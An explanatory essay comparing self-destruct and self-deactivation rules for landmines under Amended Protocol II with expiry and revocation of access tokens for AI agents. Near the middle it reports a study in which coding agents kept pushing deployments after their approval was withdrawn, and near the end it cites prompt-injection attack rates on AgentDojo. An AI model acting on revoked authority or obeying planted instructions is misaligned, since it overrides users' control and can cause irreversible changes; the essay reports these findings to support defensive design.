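# Expiry as a fail-safe default in munitions and in software credentials

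## What expiry does in a mine and in an access token

Expiry ends a function or a permission at a time fixed in advance, with no further command needed. Some landmines destroy or disable themselves hours or days after landing. Software credentials, the pieces of data that let one program act inside another, may expire after minutes or years. In both cases, the person who could end the danger by hand may be absent, mistaken or out of reach when the time comes. Fixing the expiry time at the start removes the need for that person to act.

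### A mine with a four-hour timer

An artillery unit can delay an advancing column by firing mines across a road. Treaties call these remotely delivered mines, and soldiers call them scatterable mines. They can also be delivered by missile, rocket, mortar or aircraft, whereas soldiers have to place older types by hand. The National Academies' *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) describes the antipersonnel versions as scattered randomly on the surface and programmed to self-destruct or self-deactivate after a certain period. Because they land at random, nobody can return to marked spots to remove them.

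If the unit chose a four-hour setting, each mine arms after landing and starts a timer. Anyone who sets it off in the second hour suffers the same harm as from an ordinary mine. At the end of the fourth hour, the mine self-destructs: the timer fires its charge, whether or not anyone has come near. Designers can back this up with self-deactivation, in which the mine stops working because an essential component, such as a battery, is permanently exhausted. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a treaty summary from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists both mechanisms as compulsory for mines delivered by aircraft, artillery or missiles.

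### An agent with a five-minute token

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one application access to an account at another. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. If she handed over her password, the printing service would have full access to her account until she changed it, and changing it would shut out every other application too. Under OAuth, she instead logs in to a server that the photo site trusts. This server, called the issuer, gives the printing service a token, which is a string that stands for specific permissions and a lifetime. The photo site, called the relying party, checks the token before it releases any photos. The token's lifetime, counted from the moment of issue, is its time-to-live, or TTL.

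An AI agent could take the printing service's place. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) use "AI agent" to mean a system that calls databases, browsers and other companies' programming interfaces without a person directing each call. The user states a goal, such as "triage these tickets", and a language model turns it into a series of operations. The relying party receives a request and a token, but an ordinary token carries no record of the goal. Surapani and colleagues therefore object to standing privileges, the broad credentials that an operator gives an agent before anyone knows what the task will need. They favour just-in-time grants, which an issuer gives only when a task needs access and which end with the task or at a time limit.

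*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft internet standard, shows how short such a grant can be. Its example is a company whose staff use a wiki and a chat service from different vendors, and it applies the same procedure to an AI agent that needs an outside tool. If an agent takes the wiki's place, the user first signs in with the company's identity provider. The agent then asks the provider for a signed token that names the user, the agent, the chat service and the permitted operations, which in the example are reading messages and reading their history. The token lasts 300 seconds. The agent presents it to the chat vendor's authorization server, which checks, among other things, that the token is genuine, unexpired and meant for that server. If the agent presents it after six minutes, the server should return an error.

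A mine carries its clock and its means of destruction inside its case, whereas a token is only data. The token doesn't change when its 300 seconds run out, and a copy in a log file looks the same the next day. Its expiry means only that the relying party refuses to honour it.

### When the order to stop cannot arrive

Revocation ends a permission through a later command, which must reach whoever enforces the permission. Two hours after the unit fires the mines onto the road, the two sides agree a ceasefire. The commander wants the minefield gone but cannot order the mines to self-destruct, because they have no radio receivers. Their timers detonate them two hours later. Expiry still works because each mine already carried the instruction to self-destruct when the unit fired it. After that, expiry depends only on the mine's own timer, power supply and detonator.

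The drawback, in the same example, is that the mines stay as dangerous as before until they explode, even after the ceasefire. In general, suppose a permission starts at time s with lifetime L, someone decides at time r to end it, and the order takes time d to reach the enforcer. The permission then ends at the earlier of s + L and r + d. If no order can arrive, d is infinite and the permission ends at s + L. If a user decides to revoke a 300-second token after 120 seconds and the order is lost, the agent keeps its authority for another 180 seconds. With a 24-hour token, the agent keeps it for another 23 hours and 58 minutes.

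Even three minutes is a long time for a program that makes several calls a second. *AI Identity* (2026), a study of standards for identifying agents, judges conventional token expiry too coarse for the speed at which an agent's actions spread through chained tool calls. It recommends the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, under which an issuer notifies every subscribed relying party of a revocation or a suspicious session. That makes d small while the network is up. When the network is down, a subscriber cannot distinguish a lost message from one that was never sent, and unless it is designed to treat silence as a warning, it goes on accepting the token. The expiry date then limits the damage, so an operator who has push notices still has a reason to keep token lifetimes short.

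Withdrawing permission quickly does not help if the service that carries out the action never checks whether the permission still holds. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software deployment under an approval that the owner then withdraws. The service that carries out the deployment checks only that the files and the target are unchanged. They are, so the deployment goes ahead. Santos-Grueiro tested this with coding agents running on the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, which fixed bugs and then tried to publish to a production system after losing permission. A service that checked only the state of the resource applied all twelve of the revoked changes. A service that also checked the approval at the moment it wrote each change applied none. In eleven of the twelve cases with this added check, the agents went on to publish to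 a staging system, for which they had separate permission and which their instructions named as the fallback.

Telling the agent is a weaker remedy because its effect depends on the model. In another set of tasks, Santos-Grueiro found that a timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorized changes by those three models but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. The proposed design has the service that makes the change decide whether to allow it. If a different service holds the approval, the design also uses expiry. The approval service issues a reservation for one exact change, which can be used only once and within a limited time. The service making the change uses up the reservation in the same operation.

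### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

A fail-safe default puts a system in its less dangerous state when nobody acts or when something breaks. In practice, a system can do this in one case but not the other.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* lists "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles and credits the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. The rule is to refuse access unless a permission exists. In a large system somebody will forget something, and it is better for the omission to cause a refusal. A legitimate user left off a list of people allowed in will soon complain, whereas an intruder left off a list of people to keep out can get in, and ordinary use of the system may never reveal the error.

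Outside computing, engineers usually use "fail-safe" to mean that a broken machine moves to a safe state. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, for example, so a burst hose applies them. This meaning does not involve permission, and it can conflict with the computing one. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later review of the 1975 list, illustrates the computing principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. If that door had an electric lock and the power failed, keeping it shut would best protect the stock but opening it would best protect the people inside, so someone has to decide beforehand which danger matters more.

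A token that expires satisfies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults if the relying party demands a valid token for every request and treats an expired one as no token at all. The holder then has no more access than a stranger, and nobody has to act to revoke it. Saltzer and Schroeder list checking every request as a separate principle, complete mediation. They warn against systems that remember the result of an earlier check, since a later change of authority may make the remembered answer wrong. If a service checks the date once and then leaves the session open indefinitely, expiry doesn't end the holder's access. A service that ignores dates and accepts every correctly signed token that isn't on a revocation list breaks the principle of fail-safe defaults more plainly, because a token left off the list by mistake still gives access.

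Whether expiry is fail-safe in the engineer's sense depends on what breaks. If the issuer crashes, it issues no new tokens, the old ones expire, and access ends. If the relying party's clock stops, an old token keeps working until somebody notices. In a mine, self-destruction needs a working timer, power and detonator. If the timer fails, the result may be a live mine on the road, so a designer cannot call that mechanism fail-safe on its own. Self-deactivation is much closer to the train brake, because a dead battery makes the mine inoperable, provided the mine cannot fire without it. Expiry therefore works well when messages are lost or people are absent, but it protects against a broken part only if the dangerous function needs that part.

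### Three questions for any expiry

These distinctions reduce to three questions about both a minefield and an agent's credentials. Does the function end on time? Does anything prolong it? Is the state afterward safe?

Testers can determine by experiment whether a mine or token expires on time. A mine that is still live after its set time has failed, even if nobody steps on it, so testers can lay a few thousand mines and count the failures. To test a token, they can present it after it has expired and see whether the service accepts it.

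Prolongation is harder to spot, because every component may be working as its designer intended. In the chat example from Parecki and colleagues, the agent uses the five-minute token only to obtain an access token, which lasts 86,400 seconds, or one day. The first token expires on schedule, but the agent still has access for the rest of the day. Their draft lets the chat vendor's server set the access token's lifetime under its own policy. A refresh token, a longer-lived credential used to obtain new access tokens, can extend access further. A mine's timer can't be renewed this way, but a unit can keep the road closed just as effectively by firing a new salvo every four hours.

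The safe state is the condition the designer intends for the system after expiry, and the actual condition may fall short of it. A mine that destroys itself leaves a small crater and fragments. A mine that merely deactivates leaves an intact case with explosive inside, and a farmer who finds it cannot tell it from a live one. An expired token does no harm in itself, but its expiry does not undo what an agent did with it, such as sending messages, deleting files or deploying code. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token may also stay valid after the task is complete, or expire halfway through. If it expires halfway through, the agent must seek new authority, and the new approval does not re-establish what the work was for.

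## What the law of mines requires: self-destruction and self-deactivation

Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) sets how reliably a mine must expire. The CCW is a 1980 framework agreement with separate protocols on particular weapons. States adopted the amended text on 3 May 1996, and it entered into force on 3 December 1998, according to UNODA. The Protocol limits the use of landmines without banning them. Its negotiators could not agree on a total ban on anti-personnel mines, which led to the separate Ottawa Convention. The rules apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states, and they bind every party to the fighting. According to the CCW Amended Protocol II Annual Conference's *Final document* (2025), 107 states had accepted the Protocol by 11 November 2025, including China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine and the United States.

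### Three definitions tested on one mine

The International Committee of the Red Cross published the full text in *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005). Article 2 defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground and designed to explode when a person or vehicle is present, comes near or touches it. It also defines three ways a munition can end its own working life.

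Article 2(10) defines a self-destruction mechanism as one that works automatically and "secures the destruction of the munition", whether it is built into the mine or attached to the outside. The four-hour mine on the road has a mechanism of this kind.

Under Article 2(11), a self-neutralization mechanism also works automatically, but it must be built into the munition, and it makes the munition inoperable while leaving it in one piece. Suppose the clock pushes a steel plate between the detonator and the main charge at four hours. A soldier who then steps on the mine may set off the detonator, but the main charge stays intact.

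Under Article 2(12), a munition self-deactivates through the "irreversible exhaustion of a component", such as a battery, that it needs to work. If a mine fires electrically and its battery lasts 90 days, a soldier who steps on it on day 91 will not set it off, because the battery can no longer supply current.

Self-neutralization can fail in the same way as self-destruction. If the clock stops after three hours, nothing moves the plate and the mine stays live. Only self-deactivation needs no action at the end, because the battery drains anyway.

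The wording of Article 2(12) excludes some designs that look self-deactivating. Suppose a mine has a spring-loaded pressure fuse and a battery that only runs the self-destruction clock. When the battery dies, the mine can no longer destroy itself but can still kill. It is not self-deactivating, because the fuse never needed the battery. A mine whose battery fails in the cold and recovers in warmer weather does not qualify either, because the exhaustion is reversible.

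### The 30-day and 120-day limits

Paragraph 3(a) of the Protocol's Technical Annex requires remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement, with no more than 10% of activated mines failing to do so. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, and the two mechanisms together must leave no more than one in a thousand activated mines able to function as a mine 120 days after emplacement.

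For a field of 10,000 mines, this means up to 1,000 may remain after day 30 and up to 10 may still work on day 120. If self-destruction only just meets the requirement, the backup has to disable at least 990 of the remaining 1,000 mines.

Let p be the share of mines that have not self-destructed, and let q be the share of those in which the backup has also failed. The share still working is p × q, which must not exceed 0.001. If p is 0.1, q can be at most 0.01. If the self-destruction mechanism is more reliable and p is 0.01, q can be as high as 0.1. If p were 0.001, the mines would meet the 120-day limit without a backup, although the annex would still require one.

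The 1-in-100 figure applies only to mines whose self-destruction has failed, which are the hardest for a manufacturer to collect in large numbers. If self-destruction and self-deactivation fail independently, self-deactivation fails as often in those mines as in any others, so the manufacturer can measure its failure rate in an ordinary sample with the self-destruction circuit disconnected. If one cause, such as extreme cold, can stop both mechanisms, a good result in that sample is much weaker evidence that self-deactivation will work when self-destruction has failed.

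The annex applies the same 30-day limit to every mine, whatever self-destruct time the unit chose. A mine set for four hours that explodes on day 29 therefore complies with both the 30-day and 120-day limits, though anyone who trusted the setting and used the road on day two was in danger. The annex sets no intermediate limit between days 30 and 120, so a tenth of the field may lawfully stay live for much of that time.

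Both percentages apply only to "activated" mines, a term that Article 2 does not define. On a natural reading, a mine that never armed after landing is excluded from both, although it still contains explosive. The 120-day limit covers only mines that can still "function as a mine", meaning explode because of a person or vehicle. A mine with a dead battery does not count against that limit, even though its explosive is intact and somebody still has to remove it.

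### Which mines must expire

The Protocol's demands depend on the mine's target and on how it reached the ground.

| Mine | Expiry requirement |
|---|---|
| Anti-personnel, remotely delivered | 30-day and 120-day limits, without exception |
| Anti-personnel, placed by hand in the open | The same limits |
| Anti-personnel, placed by hand in a fenced, marked and monitored area | None, but the unit must clear the mines before it abandons the area |
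| Anti-vehicle, remotely delivered | Self-destruction or self-neutralization, plus a backup, "to the extent feasible" |
| Anti-vehicle, placed by hand | None |

Article 5 lets an army that places anti-personnel mines by hand rely on soldiers instead of expiry mechanisms. It may use mines that never expire if it marks the perimeter of the mined area, has soldiers monitor it, and keeps civilians out with fences or other means. It must clear the mines before it leaves, or hand the area to another state's forces that accept the same duties.

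This arrangement is weakest when the army loses the ground. Article 5(3) excuses a party from guarding and clearing the field until it regains control, if enemy action has forced it out or made compliance impossible. The forces that take over must keep up the protections "to the maximum extent feasible", but they did not lay the mines and may have no map of them. Designers build expiry into mines for this situation, because a mine that expires becomes harmless without action by either army.

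A further exception covers mines that throw their fragments sideways in an arc of less than 90 degrees. A unit may place these on or above the ground without a fence for up to 72 hours if it stays in the immediate vicinity and monitors the area to keep civilians out. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* includes an understanding, declared by the United States on joining, that watching the approaches to such mines is an acceptable form of monitoring. The 72-hour limit is an expiry date for the unit's permission, and nothing in the mine changes when it passes. If the soldiers forget, the mine keeps working, much as an expired token would at a service that never checked the date.

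Mines fired from the ground over less than 500 metres do not count as remotely delivered if the unit laying them follows Article 5. A vehicle that throws mines a short way behind it can therefore lay non-expiring ones inside a guarded perimeter.

Anti-vehicle mines have much looser rules. Article 6(3) requires expiry mechanisms on remotely delivered ones only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no minimum success rate or fixed number of days. The mine should stop working when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was placed, which the army using it is best placed to judge. The Protocol defines "feasible" only for precautions to protect civilians, where it means practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. UNODA's summary is therefore stricter than the treaty, because it lists self-destruction and self-deactivation as compulsory for every mine delivered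 by aircraft, artillery or missile. For anti-vehicle mines that soldiers place by hand, the Protocol requires records and eventual clearance but no expiry.

The 30-day and 120-day limits apply only to anti-personnel mines, which Article 2(3) defines as those "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. More than a dozen states, including China, France, Germany and Israel, declared on joining that an anti-handling device, which explodes a mine when somebody tampers with it, does not make a vehicle mine an anti-personnel mine. On this reading, the limits do not apply to a vehicle mine with such a device, even though a person can set it off by trying to lift it.

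### Booby-trapped mines, records and clearance

An anti-handling device could also keep a mine dangerous after it expires. Suppose a mine's main fuse runs on a battery that runs out after 90 days, while a separate spring-loaded switch underneath fires the charge if anyone lifts the case. On day 100 a truck can drive over the mine safely, but a clearance worker who picks it up will die. Article 3(6) prohibits armies from using a self-deactivating mine whose anti-handling device can still function after the mine has ceased to. The device is lawful if it stops working when the mine does, for instance because both draw on the same battery.

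Records help clearance workers judge when a minefield should have expired. Under Article 6(1), an army may not use remotely delivered mines unless it records them. Since nobody knows where each mine landed, the annex requires the record to give the estimated area, usually by its corner points, as well as the number and types of mines, the date and time of laying, and the self-destruction periods. If a unit laid 400 mines at noon on 1 March with a 48-hour setting, clearance workers can tell from the record that all 400 should have exploded by noon on 3 March, but not which ones failed to.

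For that reason, expiry does not replace clearance in the Protocol. Article 10 requires the party in control of an area to clear, remove, destroy or maintain all mines there "without delay after the cessation of active hostilities", and it makes no exception for mines whose timers have run out. Each side must also give the other, and the United Nations Secretary-General, its mine records for areas it no longer controls. A side may withhold these records for security reasons while either army is still on the other's territory.

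These duties can begin long after the fighting stops. South Korea, where the fighting stopped in 1953, declared that "cessation of active hostilities" means, in its case, that a stable peace has replaced the Korean armistice.

### Who checks the figures

Under the annex, mines "shall be designed and constructed" to meet the limits. This standard applies to the product, so a bad result on one battlefield does not by itself prove a breach. If a fifth of the mines in a field fail to self-destruct, the state that laid them can answer that the design meets the 10% limit and that mud, rough handling or a bad batch explains the difference. Another state would need test data to disprove this, and the manufacturer or its government usually holds those data.

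The Protocol specifies no confidence level for tests, but testing to 90% confidence takes many mines. Showing that no more than 10% of mines fail to self-destruct takes 22, all of which must explode on time. Showing that no more than one in a thousand still functions after 120 days takes about 2,300, none of which may still function by then. A tester who assumes that the two mechanisms fail independently can check the backup separately against the 1-in-100 figure, which takes 230. The assumption saves about 2,000 mines, so a government has a financial reason to make it whether or not it is true.

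No outside body repeats these tests. The Protocol provides for an annual conference, annual national reports and consultation between states, but it creates no inspectorate or test laboratory. The national reports may cover "steps taken to meet technical requirements", but no provision obliges a state to publish a failure rate. Article 14 obliges states to punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the Protocol, but this would rarely apply to an engineer whose mines fail too often.

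In 2025, 68 of the 107 parties submitted a report. Four of them, including South Korea and Cabo Verde, did not make their reports available to the other parties, except for one form in Cabo Verde's. A state that may one day have to clear another state's mines has to rely on what the other state chooses to tell it, whereas a service that receives an access token can check the expiry date itself.

Paragraph 3(c) of the annex let a state that could not comply with the numerical limits at once postpone them for up to nine years after the Protocol entered into force, but only for mines made before that date. In the meantime, its remotely delivered anti-personnel mines needed only one of the two mechanisms. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database show that China, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine postponed the limits for both remotely delivered and hand-placed mines, and Belarus for hand-placed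 mines only. Hungary expressly declined the extra time. Under the annex's wording, the period ended for every state on 3 December 2007, so Russia, which joined in 2005, gained little more than two years.

The annual conference is the natural place to raise these questions, but the parties have had trouble agreeing even on how to proceed. The 27th conference, in Geneva on 11 November 2025, held a single plenary meeting. According to its final document, the parties did not adopt the agenda or confirm the rules of procedure because they lacked consensus on both. They did approve a two-day experts' meeting for 2026 and appeal to more states to join. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will reports in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) that the problem is wider, with some states using procedural objections to prevent substantial debate at CCW meetings. The International Peace Bureau's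 *International Disarmament Meetings and Key Dates* (2026) lists the 28th conference for 13 November 2026.

### The attempt to bind anti-vehicle mines

States tried for years to close the gap left by Article 6(3). The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the Work in 2006 on Mines Other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2006) describes the last round of talks before a review conference that November. After four years, delegations still disagreed about whether detectors must be able to find anti-vehicle mines and how long the mines may stay active. The coordinator left both issues out of his first compromise text because he saw no possible consensus on them.

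Many delegations wanted binding rules. Others replied that such rules could weaken essential national defences while only marginally reducing a humanitarian problem they considered already limited. They would accept only voluntary best practices. As a compromise, one delegation proposed letting states join the new protocol and decide separately whether to accept its rules on detection and active life. Some found this promising, but critics disliked putting optional rules in a protocol that was itself optional, and having obligations that bound only some members.

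The coordinator's final draft set out all three approaches. The binding version dropped the words "to the extent feasible" and would have required remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines to have self-destruction or self-neutralization, with self-deactivation as a backup. The same rule would have covered hand-placed anti-vehicle mines outside a marked perimeter, which Amended Protocol II does not require to expire. States that needed time could have postponed compliance for up to 12 years.

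The draft's figures appeared among its best practices and closely followed those for anti-personnel mines. At most 10% of activated mines were to remain after 45 days, and at most one in a thousand was to still work after 120 days. The draft improved on the 1996 text by attaching a 90% confidence level to the 10% limit, but it attached none to the one-in-a-thousand limit, which is much harder to test. A footnote left the assessment of reliability "to the discretion of each State", so even the states that wanted more reliable mines had not secured any outside check on reliability.

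This work did not produce a separate protocol on anti-vehicle mines. In November 2025 the parties still described Amended Protocol II as the only international instrument that covers all types of mines.

### Expiry in the definition of a cluster munition

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions gives expiry mechanisms a smaller role. It bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, or bomblets, each weighing less than 20 kilograms, and does not apply to mines. Most bomblets are meant to explode on impact, and the danger to civilians comes largely from those that do not. The Convention therefore defines a self-destruction mechanism as additional to the munition's main fuse, since its purpose is to destroy bomblets that failed to explode when they should have.

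Article 2 of that Convention excludes a weapon from the definition, and so from the ban, only if it meets all five conditions. It must contain fewer than ten submunitions. Each must weigh more than four kilograms, be able to detect and engage a single target, and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. A shell with 80 small bomblets is therefore illegal for the Convention's members, no matter how reliably the bomblets destroy themselves.

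The drafters thus treated self-destruction and self-deactivation as necessary but insufficient, and they set no permissible failure rate. A weapon with fewer than ten submunitions leaves few duds even if the mechanism is poor, whereas a 10% failure rate in a field of 10,000 mines leaves 1,000. The conditions are also easier to verify than a failure rate. An inspector can open one weapon, count and weigh the submunitions and look for the two mechanisms, without testing 2,300 submunitions.

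## How a software credential expires and who enforces the date

An access token's expiry date takes effect only when a service compares it with a clock and refuses the request. Expiry therefore depends on which service checks the date, when it checks, and what it does if the date is missing.

### One task, from consent to refusal

A user asks an AI agent to sort last month's bank transactions into budget categories. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, use a similar example, a financial management service that needs a customer's transaction history. Their document is a working draft meant to replace the 2012 OAuth standard. Under its rules, the task runs as follows:

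1. The agent sends the user to the bank's authorization server, which is the issuer. The user logs in there and agrees that the agent may read transactions but not move money.
2. The issuer sends a temporary code back through the user's browser. The agent exchanges this code for an access token.
3. To make the token, the issuer writes down the permitted operations, known as the scope, and an expiry time. It signs the result with a private key.
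4. The agent attaches the token to every request it sends to the bank's transaction server, which is the relying party.
5. The transaction server checks the token and either returns the transactions or refuses.

*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines a token format that many issuers use. A JWT holds named fields called claims, and the "exp" claim gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. If the bank issues a ten-minute token at 10:00:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, the value of "exp" is 1796119800. The relying party must refuse the token at that time or later, so a request at 10:09:59 succeeds and one at 10:10:00 fails. Software may allow a small leeway, usually no more than a few minutes, for differences between clocks.

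Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* lists the checks a relying party must make. The transaction server confirms that the JWT is an access token, comes from the expected issuer and names this server as its audience. It verifies the signature with the issuer's published key, rejects unsigned tokens and confirms that the current time is earlier than the "exp" time. Hardt and colleagues also require it to check the token's scope, so a request to transfer money fails if the scope doesn't cover transfers, even before the token expires.

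The signature prevents the agent from extending its own access. Anyone who holds an unencrypted token can read it and could change 1796119800 to a date in 2030, but the signature would no longer match the contents, and only the issuer's private key can produce one that does. Malicious text that misleads the language model cannot change the date either, because the transaction server compares two numbers without using the model.

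After 10:10, the server should return an "invalid_token" error, and the agent may request a new token and try again. The date governs only whether the server accepts a request. If the agent asks for a ten-year export at 10:09:59, the server may still be sending data at 10:15. Jones explains in *Clarify meaning of exp claim in ID Token* that the date on an ID token, which identifies the logged-in user to a website, limits only when the website may start the session. Some developers have misread it as a limit on the whole session.

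### How long a token may last

The JWT standard makes the "exp" claim optional, so a valid JWT may never expire. Bertocci's stricter profile requires the claim in every access token. Products differ in how they handle a JWT without one. The application server TomEE rejects such tokens by default, which is fail-safe in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, although its developers later added a setting to accept them, as Apache TomEE's *Support JWT tokens without an exp claim* records. Apigee is a product that screens requests to companies' programming interfaces. In the forum thread *Why does VerifyJWT return success*, a customer reports that Apigee's check passed a token with no expiry date, which means that a forgotten date creates permanent access.

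None of these standards sets a maximum lifetime. Hardt and colleagues advise issuers to keep tokens short-lived so that a leaked one does less damage, but they give no number. Bertocci's sample token expires about 245 days after it is issued. By contrast, Amended Protocol II requires remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to self-destruct within 30 days.

Without an upper limit on expiry, a relying party has no standard basis for rejecting an absurd date. Heenan suggested a limit in *clients should be required to send a 'reasonable' exp in request object* after finding a client whose signed requests expired in the year 51026. Some servers accepted that date, which the client had probably produced by writing the time in milliseconds instead of seconds.

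The user's consent also has its own end date, which may be months after the token's. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) proposes a way for the issuer to send the client the consent's end date.

### Local checks and lookups

The ten-minute token is self-contained, meaning it holds everything the transaction server needs to check it without contacting anyone. The alternative is a reference token, a random string that the server would have to look up with the issuer.

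*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way to do the lookup. The relying party sends the token to the issuer, which checks whether it has expired or been revoked and whether this relying party may accept it. The issuer replies that the token is active or inactive. If the issuer lacks the information to decide, it should reply "inactive", which is another fail-safe default.

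Self-contained tokens save work because the issuer applies the bank's access policy once, when it creates the token, and the transaction server doesn't have to apply it again for every request. But the token records the decision made at 10:00. If the user changes her mind at 10:02, the token doesn't change, because it can't receive new instructions any more than a mine with no radio receiver can. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) points out that stopping such a token immediately takes extra messages between the issuer and the relying party, for which no standard existed at the time. It offers short lifetimes as an alternative.

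If the relying party checks the token with the issuer on every request, revocation takes effect at the next request. But each check adds a network round trip, and the relying party cannot work without the issuer. Many systems compromise by caching each answer for a while. Richer warns that a revoked token keeps working during that window, and forbids caching an answer past the token's expiry time.

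The table applies these three methods to the ten-minute token.

| Relying party's method | User revokes at 10:02 | Issuer crashes at 10:02 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks signature and date itself | Works until 10:10 | Works until 10:10 |
| Queries the issuer on every request | Stops at 10:02 | Stops at 10:02, if silence counts as refusal |
| Queries the issuer and keeps each answer for three minutes | Stops by 10:05 | Stops by 10:05, if silence counts as refusal |

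A revocation request can fail. If the issuer's revocation service replies that it is temporarily unavailable, Lodderstedt and colleagues require the client to assume that the token still exists. They require issuers to support revocation for refresh tokens but only recommend it for access tokens. If an issuer supports only what is required, an agent's current access token may keep working until it expires, even after the user cancels the agent's access. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that a security tool could send to have an issuer revoke all of a user's tokens. That would help after a break-in, but a relying party that checks tokens locally would still need some way to learn of the revocation.

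Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, consider it extremely hard or even impossible to revoke tokens that relying parties check offline. They think the delay of an online lookup is usually worth accepting because network access is now so common. That seems reasonable for booking a holiday, but less so for work that must continue through an outage, when the relying party cannot complete the lookup.

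### Temporary cloud credentials and just-in-time grants

Cloud providers apply the same idea to the keys that programs use to reach storage, databases and servers. A permanent key works until someone deletes it. To get a temporary key, a program proves its identity to the provider's token service and requests a role, such as one that can read one folder of sales data. The token service returns a key that lasts, for example, an hour. After that, the provider's other services reject it.

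A just-in-time grant adds an approval step before access begins. Suppose an agent has to repair a damaged table in a live database. It requests write access for 30 minutes and gives a reason. A person or an automated policy approves the request, and the system raises the agent's permissions, which administrators call elevation. The extra access should end after 30 minutes or when the repair is finished.

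When an agent is given administrator rights to a database for 30 minutes, whether those rights end on time depends on how the system granted them. One common method is to add the agent's account to the group of database administrators and schedule a job to remove it half an hour later. The membership itself has no end date, so the agent remains an administrator if the scheduler crashes, the directory is unreachable, somebody renames the group or the removal job has lost its own permissions. The other method leaves the group alone and issues a credential with a signed expiry time 30 minutes away. No job has to run at the end of the half hour, because the database will refuse the expired credential.

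The approver's screen may show "30 minutes" for both grants, but only the signed credential expires in the sense used here. The group membership stays in place until a scheduled job revokes it, and that revocation can fail. A directory can avoid this problem by storing an end date with each membership and ignoring the membership after that date. The job then only deletes memberships that no longer have any effect, so access still ends on time if the job fails.

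Ending access when a task ends always requires revocation, because nobody knows in advance when the agent will finish. Subramanian and Sengupta's example relies on revocation repeatedly. A user gives a coordinating agent called Atlas a $5,000 budget for a trip to Paris. Atlas lets a flight agent called Skyway hold, but not buy, tickets worth up to $1,500. Once the user approves the plan, Atlas revokes the hold-only tokens and issues new ones that permit spending. If one of those revocations fails, Skyway has both the old token and the new one until the old one expires, so giving each token an expiry time limits the effect of the failure.

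### Delegation along a chain of agents

When Atlas delegates authority to Skyway, Skyway's token should expire no later than the token it came from. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) makes this a rule. It also requires a child token to keep its parent's action and resource, allow no more calls than the parent, and allow fewer further delegations. If the parent expires at time e, an agent that delegates at time t can therefore give the child a lifetime of at most e − t.

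A seat-selection agent, added here to the Paris example, makes a chain of three.

| Agent | Token issued | Lifetime requested | Latest permitted expiry | Token expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 09:00 | 60 minutes | Set by the user | 10:00 |
| Skyway | 09:20 | 30 minutes | 10:00 | 09:50 |
| Seat agent | 09:40 | 30 minutes | 09:50 | 09:50 |

The seat agent receives ten minutes instead of the 30 it asked for. The check has to compare the tokens' expiry times rather than their TTLs. Skyway's token also had a TTL of 30 minutes, so a rule that a child's TTL may not exceed its parent's would have allowed the full request. The seat agent's token would then have lasted until 10:10, ten minutes after the user's own grant to Atlas had ended. Under that rule, ten agents could extend a 30-minute permission to nearly five hours if each passed on a new token just before its own expired.

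The airline's booking service can enforce the rule again when the seat agent presents its token. AGENTCAP's gateway, the program between agents and their tools, follows the chain from the last token back to the first. At each step it checks the signature, the limits inherited from the parent and whether anyone has revoked the token. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines an agent's authority as what all the permissions along its chain have in common, counting only those that have not expired. The chain then ends at the earliest expiry time in it, so even a faulty 10:10 token would stop working at 09:50. Tallam traces the idea to macaroons, an older kind of credential whose added conditions can only narrow the holder's authority.

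Following the chain also makes early revocation work. If the user cancels Atlas's grant at 09:45, a booking service that checks only the seat agent's date will accept that agent's requests for another five minutes, while one that also checks Atlas's grant will refuse them immediately. Subramanian and Sengupta treat this kind of revocation as the user's emergency stop.

Under this rule, agents near the end of a long chain get only the time that is left. To give the seat agent half an hour, the user would also have to extend Atlas's and Skyway's grants, and a compromised Atlas could then do damage for longer.

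### What the 2026 designs tested

AGENTCAP requires a separate token for every tool call. In its sample banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in material an agent reads during banking, travel and office tasks. Across 949 attacks, the share that succeeded fell from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. The agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks, with the rate falling by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. They ran each condition once, so the smaller differences may be partly chance, but the fall in successful attacks is far too large to be explained by chance.

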